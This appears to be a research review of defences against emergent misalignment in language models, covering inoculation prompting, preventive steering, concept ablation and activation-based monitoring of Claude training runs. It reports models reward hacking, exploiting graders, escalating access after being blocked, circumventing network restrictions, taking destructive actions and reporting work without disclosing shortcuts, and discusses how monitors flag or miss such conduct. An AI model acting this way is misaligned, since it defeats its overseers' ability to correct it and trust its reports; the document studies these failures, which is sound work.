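- Mistral-Small-24B learned from about 1,000 examples of reward hacking, and both methods again brought misalignment to zero.
- Mistral-Small-24B also learned to answer maths problems in a mixture of languages. When the aim was to prevent one of them, steering left less of it than the best of six prompting set-ups.

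In the language task, the SPAR team also added the Spanish and French vectors together, which produced a model that answered almost entirely in German. Subtracting the Spanish vector during training made the model use more Spanish, but training prompts that told it never to speak Spanish had the opposite of the intended effect.

The team then put the inoculation prompt back at test time. The trait returned less strongly in steered models than in inoculated ones on every task except reward hacking, where the two were about equal. This comparison slightly favors steering, because the steered models had never seen the prompt in training. The team also tried adding the "evil" vector back, but it caused little misalignment even in models trained without protection, so this test was not very informative.

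One reader objected that both misalignment tests relied on Betley's original eight questions, and that there was little misalignment to remove: without protection, the rate was 1.4% after training on reward hacking and 2.6% after training on wrong trivia answers. Sampling more answers to the same eight questions doesn't fix this, and Betley's own rate fell by about two-thirds on a broader set of questions. The objection is a good one, because if both methods reduce 1.4% to zero, we learn almost nothing about which is stronger. It applies less to the language experiments, where the differences were large.

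The SPAR team acknowledge that inoculation may still be better for training frontier models, either because it suppresses bad traits more effectively or because it interferes less with learning. They did not test models of that size, or training in which a model learns from its own answers. The same reader pointed out that inoculation also does not intervene on the activations, so interpretability tools remain a more independent check on the finished model.

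### Traits that a prompt can't bring out

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison, with nine set-ups across five model families. Each dataset taught an unwanted trait alongside a wanted one. For example, one might teach the model to give dangerous advice about extreme sports and to write in French. A method that stopped the model from learning anything would prevent the bad advice but also fail to teach the French. On average, neither inoculation nor preventive steering was clearly better. They made different trade-offs between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one, and the margins of error were wide.

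In three of the set-ups, prompts could not reliably bring out the trait. In one, the training answers were in French encoded with a letter-shifting cipher that the model didn't know, and the aim was to teach French without the cipher. Another used hate speech, which the model refused to write, and the third used a base model that followed instructions poorly. Inoculation was among the weakest methods on these tasks, while preventive steering worked on two of the three.

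Riché and colleagues have an alternative to steering that needs no persona direction. They train a small set of added weights, called an inoculation adapter, to make the model display the unwanted trait. They keep these weights fixed while fine-tuning the model with the adapter attached, then remove the adapter. The adapters worked on all three difficult tasks. Across the nine set-ups, the basic version strongly suppressed unwanted traits but kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting or steering did. Two other, more complicated versions kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less.

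### Behaviour that returns with the prompt

An inoculated model may learn to treat the prompt as a signal for the bad behaviour, and keep behaving that way whenever it sees a similar prompt. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with a system prompt telling it that it was a malicious, evil assistant. The finished model seemed fine without a system prompt, but some harmless ones, including one that told it to be a "maximally truth-seeking AI", led it to give misaligned answers. The original model did not give such answers under the same prompts.

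In another experiment, the researchers mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography and shared an unusual format. When asked for a name in that format, models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the prompt, nine of them almost never showed the persona, but it returned nearly 100% of the time when the researchers put the prompt back. Even telling the models never to adopt an unexpected character often triggered the persona.

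The same problem affects the finding that models stay aligned after training on insecure code that users explicitly requested for teaching. When Dubiński's team gave the test questions a similar classroom framing, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

It is unclear how much of inoculation's apparent success comes from this kind of association. If association were enough, any fixed prompt should protect. In Grant's experiments, random and neutral prompts left at least 95% of the evil score in place. The forum post *inoculation prompting hides misalignment* reports a very different result for models trained on bad medical advice:

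| Prompt during training | Misaligned answers without the prompt (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 37.4 |
| Inoculation prompt | 3.6 |
| 2,500 paraphrases of the inoculation prompt | 16.7 |
| "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." | 14.3 |

The original model scored 3.7%. The sentence about mosquitoes achieved about two-thirds of the reduction, and the paraphrases did slightly worse. The two experiments used different training data, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, a developer should include a meaningless prompt as a control before crediting an inoculation prompt with changing what the model learned.

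Rewording the prompt from example to example makes it harder for the model to associate the behaviour with one exact string. *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* recommends this and reports that it works. But Grant found that larger sets of prompts protected less, which suggests that a fixed prompt looks better partly because it hides more of the behaviour. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don’t Inoculate Everything* instead avoids giving every response the same prompt, which leaves less ambiguity about when the unwanted trait applies. It reports that a narrower range of prompts triggers the unwanted trait and that the model retains wanted traits better.

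A model's activations may help developers find prompts that bring back a suppressed behaviour. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts were more likely to do this if the activations just before the model answered resembled those under the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted the behaviour better than similarity in wording or meaning. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in two sizes of Qwen2.5, but a developer could use the measurement to choose which prompts to test.

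### Inoculation in Claude's training

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published work on reward hacking in the company's production reinforcement learning environments. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation prompting reduced the resulting misalignment by 75% to 90%. They write that MacDiarmid's team reports that Anthropic "has started implementing the technique in production Claude training". They add that preventive steering isn't commonly part of production post-training.

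The conditional effect may be weaker in that kind of training, because the model learns from answers it wrote with the inoculation prompt present. Dubiński's team tested this with supervised training on wrong trivia answers. With the prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own answers and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. Training on answers that include written reasoning also seems to help, and it lowered the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. The reasoning may act as a longer inoculation prompt, since it gives a harmless explanation for each wrong answer.

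Anthropic's results fit this pattern. When its researchers added the inoculation prompt to finished answers and used them for supervised training, the model still became misaligned, especially on agentic tasks (those in which it takes actions). In reinforcement learning, however, a prompt that permits cheating can lead the model to try cheating more often, so there is more cheating for training to reward.

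### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses directions in the opposite way to preventive steering. It removes them from the activations throughout fine-tuning, so that the model has to fit the data without them. For one direction *v*, scaled to length one, each activation *h* becomes

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

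The removal also blocks the gradient along *v*, so training can't use that direction to produce the answers.

A projection of zero isn't necessarily neutral, though. Suppose again that the malice direction is (0.6, 0.8), and that a well-behaved model has the activation (1, −2). Its projection is −1. CAFT changes the activation to (1.6, −1.2), whose projection is 0, and so moves it one unit *towards* malice. The persona vectors researchers suspected that CAFT sometimes worked because this shift acted as accidental preventive steering.

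CAFT's developers tested the two effects separately in a Qwen model and a Mistral model. They first changed the activations as usual but let the gradient through. This worked almost as well as full CAFT in one model but didn't reduce misalignment at all in the other. In the second model, they then left the activations alone and deleted only the gradient, which recovered most of the benefit. So CAFT can work by either route, and its developers don't know what determines which one dominates.

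The gradient result seems to conflict with Grant's, where deleting the gradient along the "evil" vector barely helped. A likely reason is the choice of directions. CAFT's directions came from the differences in activations before and after fine-tuning, so it blocked the ones that training was going to use. Finding those directions requires running the harmful fine-tuning first, whereas preventive steering can use a vector built beforehand, even one that training would not have strengthened by itself. CAFT also did worse on average than inoculation and preventive steering in Riché's nine set-ups.

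### Good data during and after training

The most familiar precaution is to mix good data into the training set. Dubiński and colleagues report that Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared several defences applied during training, including preventive steering with an "evil" vector. The most effective was to add general instruction-following examples, chosen because an aligned model was likely to produce them and a misaligned one was not. Choosing them requires a misaligned model but not access to its activations. As with inoculation, the standard questions can miss misalignment that remains. They did so when Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with chat data.

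Riché's team also tested a penalty for changes in the model's answers to unrelated, neutral prompts. It did worst of the methods they compared. Such a penalty limits all generalization, including the kind the developer wants.

A small amount of correct data can reverse much of the damage in a model that is already misaligned. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 insecure coding answers and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% after the same number of steps. The paper gives the number of correct examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, and 35 batches of four would be 140. All of these figures are far below the 6,000 examples used to cause the misalignment.

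On a broader set of tests, retraining made every kind of misbehaviour less common, but some were still above their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from another subject mainly suppresses the spread of the misbehaviour, while data from the same subject comes closer to undoing what the model learned. They advise developers to take particular care that the data used near the end of training is correct.

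Dubiński's team found some misalignment even after much longer retraining. They trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat, and it then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When instructed in a system prompt to answer as a Python string, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often. That rate is still very low, but the problem can be larger in realistic training. In Anthropic's reward-hacking experiments, later safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some agentic tests.

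A persona direction might be useful for checking the repair. If the toxic persona latent's raised level after retraining on health advice means that some prompts could still trigger misbehaviour, a developer could measure the latent to see whether to keep testing, even when the model seems fixed on the standard questions.

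## What developers' documents show about use in production training

Anthropic's adoption of inoculation prompting shows that research on emergent misalignment can influence production training. It is harder to tell whether persona directions have been used there too. Most of the evidence comes from system cards, the documents in which a developer describes a new model and the tests it ran before release. The table separates five kinds of use because their consequences differ greatly, and orders them by how directly they affect the training of a released model.

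| Kind of use | What the developer does | Documented cases |
|---|---|---|
| Research demonstration | Tests a direction on a model trained for an experiment | OpenAI's persona features and Anthropic's persona vectors in 2025 |
| Analysis of a production model | Studies the activations of a model it is preparing to release | Persona vectors in Claude Mythos Preview |
| Monitoring of training | Reads activations while it trains such a model | Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in Mythos Preview, probes in Claude Mythos 5 |
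| Change prompted by the signal | Alters the data, tasks or procedure because of what it found | Unspecified fixes during the training of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 |
| Signal as part of training | Puts activations into the loss or reward, or steers while updating the weights | No documented case |

Developers' documents show persona vectors being used only for analysis. When developers used monitoring and made changes because of it, they relied on related tools that look for concepts such as deception in individual transcripts. The disagreement is about the fourth row.

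### Research at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's publications on persona features describe research into faults that the researchers already knew about. None reports that OpenAI stopped a production run or changed a dataset because of a persona feature, but they don't rule it out.

In 2025, Anthropic wrote that monitoring persona vectors "could allow" developers to intervene when a model drifted towards a dangerous trait. Eight months later, its researchers applied persona vectors to a Claude model.

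### Persona vectors in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists persona vectors among the tools the company's researchers used to study the model. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model when the card appeared in April, and only selected partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity work.

The researchers wanted to know why an earlier version of the model sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked or changing a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question. They collected real internal coding sessions that contained such actions, cut each one off just before the action, and had the model continue from there. They then repeated this while steering the model with a large set of persona vectors, emotion vectors (directions built from stories about characters who feel a given emotion)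 and SAE features.

Persona vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" made the model stop to think more often and act destructively less often. Emotion vectors for frustration and paranoia had the same effect. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" had the opposite effect, which Anthropic found somewhat unexpected. A developer who relied on intuition to choose which traits to monitor might well have taken a rise in calm as a good sign.

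The same pattern appeared without steering. In otherwise similar sessions, the vectors for rigour were less active just before a destructive action than just before a pause to think. They were also more active in Mythos Preview than in its base model, which suggests that post-training strengthened the tendency to deliberate.

Anthropic does not report using the rigour vectors to monitor training, although these results make them an obvious candidate for it. It compared the base model with the post-trained one, with no readings in between. It also used steering to explain the behaviour, not to remove it through training. The work is still an advance on the 2025 experiments because it shows that persona vectors affect consequential behaviour in a frontier model doing realistic work.

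The same investigation revealed two problems with basing training decisions on such directions. In one session, the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials that it hadn't been given. Subtracting a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made it do the task by ordinary means. Adding the feature strongly also stopped the search, because the model recognized the task as unsafe and refused. In some other sessions, a moderate addition made the bad action more common and a larger one made it less common. A high reading on such a feature could therefore mean that the model is about to misbehave or that it is about to refuse. The result also complicates preventive steering, which relies on the added direction to supply the unwanted behaviour, because a direction that triggers refusals would not supply it.

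Anthropic also tried to identify what post-training had changed by having the base model and the final model continue transcripts cut off just before a misaligned action. The final model cheated on tasks and acted overeagerly more often than the base model, but deception and destructive actions were modestly less common. The researchers couldn't trace these changes to particular features. The effect of steering with a feature often changed during post-training, and they found no clear correlation between a feature's effect and how much its activation had shifted. Vetter and colleagues later found a similar lack of correlation in four small open models, so it doesn't seem to be specific to one model.

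In some cases, the researchers simply searched the training data for key phrases or commands from the bad behaviour and found examples that had reinforced it. For faults like these, a text search is more useful to a developer than a feature because it points directly to the data that need fixing.

### Scanning the training transcripts

Anthropic used SAE features to monitor the training itself. It trained an SAE on a snapshot of Mythos Preview from post-training, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. An automated pipeline then used contrasting pairs of texts to find features for concepts chosen in advance, including reward hacking, deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and evaluation awareness (signs that the model suspects a test). The researchers also added features that had stood out when they examined individual transcripts.

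The scan worked as follows:

1. At intervals, the researchers sampled transcripts from post-training.
2. For each feature, they took the highest value it reached anywhere in a transcript.
3. They flagged the transcript if that value was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set, a collection of transcripts used for reference.
4. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the researchers dropped groups in which the feature had activated for a dull reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story about it.
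5. They filtered the remaining groups for notable or concerning behaviour and read the worst ones themselves.

The scan looks for troubling moments in the work the model does during training, whereas the persona monitors proposed in 2025 look for a shift in the model's general character. The scan is closer to data screening, adapted to reinforcement learning.

The highest value suits this purpose better than the average. If a deception feature has a value of 8 at five tokens of a 10,000-token transcript and 0 everywhere else, its maximum is 8, but its average is only 0.004, which would be easy to miss.

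The drawback is that long transcripts have more chances to produce a high value by accident. If each token independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, about 1% of 1,000-token transcripts and about 39% of 50,000-token transcripts would be flagged. The calibration set therefore has to match the training transcripts in length as well as content. Anthropic does not describe its calibration set.

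Even when transcripts closely resemble the calibration set, about 1% will exceed the threshold by definition, so one feature would flag about 10,000 out of a million. Twenty features would flag about 10,000 in total if they all flagged the same transcripts, and about 182,000 if each flagged transcripts independently (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.182).

Serious misbehaviour is much rarer than that. In a separate review of the training transcripts, Anthropic found that in about 0.01% of episodes the model had got around network restrictions to download material that let it shortcut its task. If a feature caught all 100 such episodes in a million, they would still make up only 1% of its 10,000 flags. The scan therefore needs Claude to sort the flags, and much of its accuracy depends on a language model reading text.

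In one of Anthropic's three examples of flagged episodes, a "strategic manipulation" feature activated as the model searched the file system for information on how its task would be scored, which it eventually found. In another, the model was supposed to work in a web browser but found a way to run commands on the computer directly, and features for snooping and bypassing security activated.

The remaining example is the best evidence that activations can show something that reading the text does not. The model had to make a code change that involved deleting files, but a bug in the training environment had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. This was a valid solution, and many reviewers would have overlooked it. But while the model considered the plan, a feature for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing activated. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding a model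 for something it internally represents as wrong might teach it to ignore restrictions more generally, as in emergent misalignment.

### From a flag to a fix

Anthropic writes that it "sometimes mitigated" training issues that the scan surfaced and that it never used feature activations "as a direct training signal". In the card's chapter on model internals, Anthropic does not identify any issue that it fixed or link a fix to a particular feature. The missing deletion tool is an obvious candidate, because restoring it would presumably have been easy, but Anthropic does not say whether it did so.

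The card gives more detail about training changes prompted by observed behaviour. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents while its own staff were using the model, nearly all involving earlier versions. It then adjusted the training at several points "with these behaviors in mind", but the card does not describe the changes.

Anthropic also had a less capable Claude model summarize several hundred thousand training transcripts and rate how concerning each summary was. This text-based review found the network circumvention. It also found that in about 0.2% of episodes, the model escalated its access to a computer after being blocked. Activations were therefore one of several sources of information about the run, and Anthropic does not report in the card how many problems only they revealed.

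### Wider coverage in later models

Anthropic ran a similar scan for Claude Opus 4.7. It monitored much more of the training for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights but have different safeguards. Their *System Card* (2026), published in June 2026, reports that Anthropic ran probes on every transcript for most of post-training, instead of sampling transcripts at intervals. The probes covered dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and evaluation awareness. As before, Claude grouped and filtered the results, and people read the most concerning ones.

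Anthropic described the consequences in almost the same way as before. It "sometimes addressed" training issues that the monitoring revealed, and it never used probe scores as a direct training signal. The similarity between the two cards suggests a regular practice rather than a one-time fix.

The published examples also show that it can be hard to predict what a probe will flag. A probe for boredom flagged a coding task in which the model found the finished solution in the project's history, used it, and reported a clean result without mentioning where the solution came from. The flag was useful, but a developer who used only the obvious probes would not have included the one for boredom.

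The same card contains the most detailed public case of a signal that did not lead to a training change. The signal was grader awareness, in which a model's activations represent whoever or whatever will score its work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, had reported a preliminary measurement. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each of tens of thousands of reinforcement learning episodes and used a natural language autoencoder to translate the activations into short descriptions. In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions mentioned a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's text did. A second classifier flagged about 0.5% of all the episodes as containing an attempt to exploit the grader.

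These descriptions sometimes include made-up details, so for Mythos 5 the researchers compared them with probes built by subtracting activations on neutral prompts from activations on prompts about grading. The two methods broadly agreed. Grader awareness was concentrated in coding environments whose graders Anthropic considered easy to exploit, and it increased during training.

The researchers then steered the model away from grader awareness in those environments. It became less likely to present minor choices as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or announce that it had followed instructions. Its reward also fell, apparently because part of it had come from habits of presentation that the model had learned to please the grader.

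Rewriting training prompts to look more like real use was a plausible remedy. It made the same habits less common, although grader awareness itself fell only modestly. But Anthropic says it made no changes to the training process in direct response to concerns about grader awareness. It considered the effects mostly superficial and saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour when it suppressed the awareness. It had also analysed a version of the model that differed from the final one in important ways.

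Anthropic measured this signal in several ways, tested its causal effect and tried a possible fix, and the run continued as before. That was a defensible decision, and a measurement can inform a decision to leave training alone. But the case shows why a long chapter on model internals is weak evidence that the findings influenced training.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that Claude models summarized about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of training. The researchers used activations mainly to examine transcripts that behavioural monitors had already flagged. In one expense-auditing task, the model wrote that it would count two overlapping charges and note the overlap, but its final answer left out the note. Descriptions of its activations included "the grader likely won't care."

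Used this way, activations help explain problems already found in the text review, and they can't catch problems that the review misses. The findings came mostly from an early snapshot of the model, so Anthropic would have had time to act on them, but its discussion of them doesn't mention any resulting change to training.

The scale of training may be one reason to start with text. Anthropic says it automatically screened 15% of the reinforcement learning transcripts for Opus 5. If those transcripts are the same 1.5 million episodes, the full set contained about 10 million, and a single feature with a threshold set to flag 1% of episodes would flag about 100,000.

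Other system cards describe using activations only to judge how far to trust the safety tests. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use. This analysis of a production model affects confidence in the test results, but the training doesn't depend on it.

### Steering in decisions about deployment

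At least one documented decision about whether to deploy a model relied partly on steering. Before Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent, a team spent 24 hours testing an early version. One of about a dozen tests was an automated audit in which the researchers steered the model away from recognizing that it was being tested. Research leadership reviewed the combined findings and approved internal use. The company later concluded that this review had missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only when staff began using the model.

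Steering also appeared in plans for a released product. Willison (2026) quotes the original version of the Fable 5 card, which described a safeguard against using the model to develop competing frontier models. If someone asked for help building a pre-training pipeline, for example, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would, without telling the user, make the answer less effective through methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning".

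Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what users ask or tell them that it won't, and Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible. By 11 June, two days after the card first appeared, Anthropic had rewritten the description to say that an Opus model takes over the request.

This was inference-time steering, meant to limit what the model could do for certain users. Anthropic did not say that the vectors represented personas, or which of the listed methods it had used. The episode suggests that the company considered steering practical for a public product. That makes engineering difficulty a less convincing explanation for why it did not use preventive steering in training, although training software is usually separate from the software that serves a model to users.

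### Has interpretability changed a training decision?

The documents support two readings. The sceptical reading is that interpretability has not changed any known training decision. Nobody outside Anthropic can name a dataset the company dropped, an environment it repaired or a run it rolled back because of a feature or probe. When the company does explain why it made a change, the reason is observed behaviour, as with the incidents during internal use. Its most thorough study of a signal in training led to no direct change. Inoculation prompting, the only method against emergent misalignment known to be part of Claude's training, doesn't require access to activations.

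On the other reading, Mythos Preview is a counterexample. Anthropic says it found training issues by monitoring activations and mitigated some of them, and it made a similar statement about Mythos 5. Mitigating an issue requires doing something differently, so Anthropic acted on what it found, even if readers don't know exactly what it changed.

The second reading is better supported if Anthropic's account is accurate. The sceptical claim is that there are no known cases, but Anthropic has reported some. Its report still establishes less than it might seem to, for three reasons.

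This evidence concerns SAE features and probes for concepts, not persona vectors. No public document shows a persona vector, or anything like OpenAI's toxic persona latent, prompting a change to a production run. A scan for deception in individual transcripts did succeed, which is encouraging for persona monitoring because both depend on directions in the model's activations keeping their meaning during training. But the scan doesn't test whether a shift in a model's general character gives useful warning of problems.

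It also doesn't establish that the activations were needed to find the issues. Claude and human reviewers read the flagged transcripts before anyone decided what to do, and a separate review was already checking the text for problems, so some of the same issues might have been found anyway. Anthropic could test this by counting the issues that led to a fix and reporting how many the text review had missed. If there were 20 such issues and the text review had found 18, the scan would have contributed two. If the text review had found only five, the case for reading activations would be much stronger.

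Finally, the fixes may have been small. Mitigating a training issue could mean anything from restoring a missing tool in one environment to redesigning a whole class of graders. A useful record would identify the signal, the change and the model's behaviour before and after, but the cards provide none of these for any fix that the scans prompted.

### What silence can and can't show

A method's absence from a system card is weak evidence that the developer does not use it. Developers choose much of the detail in these cards and have reasons to leave things out. Anthropic limits what it publishes about its internal audit because future models might learn the scenarios from their training data and recognize them as tests. The same reasoning could apply to a list of the features it monitors. When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to check a draft of the Opus 5 card's alignment section against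 internal discussions, it told the model that it did not want to disclose competitively sensitive information. That could easily include a method that improved training.

Developers can also leave things out of a draft by accident. In that review, Mythos 5 pointed out that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaved when directing other AI agents, even though Anthropic had internal reports on the subject. The company revised the card in response.

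An omission is more informative when a document covers the subject in detail. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview discusses rigour vectors in detail, from the steering results to a comparison with the base model, but doesn't report any successful change in training that resulted from them. The discussion would have been a natural place to mention one, so the omission is modest evidence that there hadn't been one, at least by the time the company wrote the card. A similar omission in OpenAI's research papers is weaker evidence, because they were never meant to describe how the company trains its products.

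Anthropic denies using feature activations or probe scores as a direct training signal. These explicit denials are stronger evidence than silence, but they do not strictly exclude preventive steering, which uses neither kind of signal.

The word "direct" also matters, because a feature can influence training indirectly. If engineers repair every environment in which a deception feature activates, the model will then earn its rewards mostly in episodes where the feature stays inactive, either because the model is honest or because the feature doesn't detect its deception. This creates some of the pressure that critics of training on internals worry about. The pressure is far weaker than it would be if the feature were part of the reward, because people make a limited number of repairs while a reward affects every episode. But developers who have acted on a monitor for long enough should not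 treat it as fully independent when they test the finished model.

A denial is also only as reliable as the developer's knowledge of its own training. In a risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledges errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes one of them, a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

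Nothing suggests that probe scores similarly leaked into the reward. But the error is relevant because it exposed the reward function to reasoning that was supposed to be kept separate from it. Anthropic itself disclosed the error, which is a reason to trust its good faith. The error is also a reason to treat "never" as the company's best understanding of a complicated system, which outsiders cannot check.
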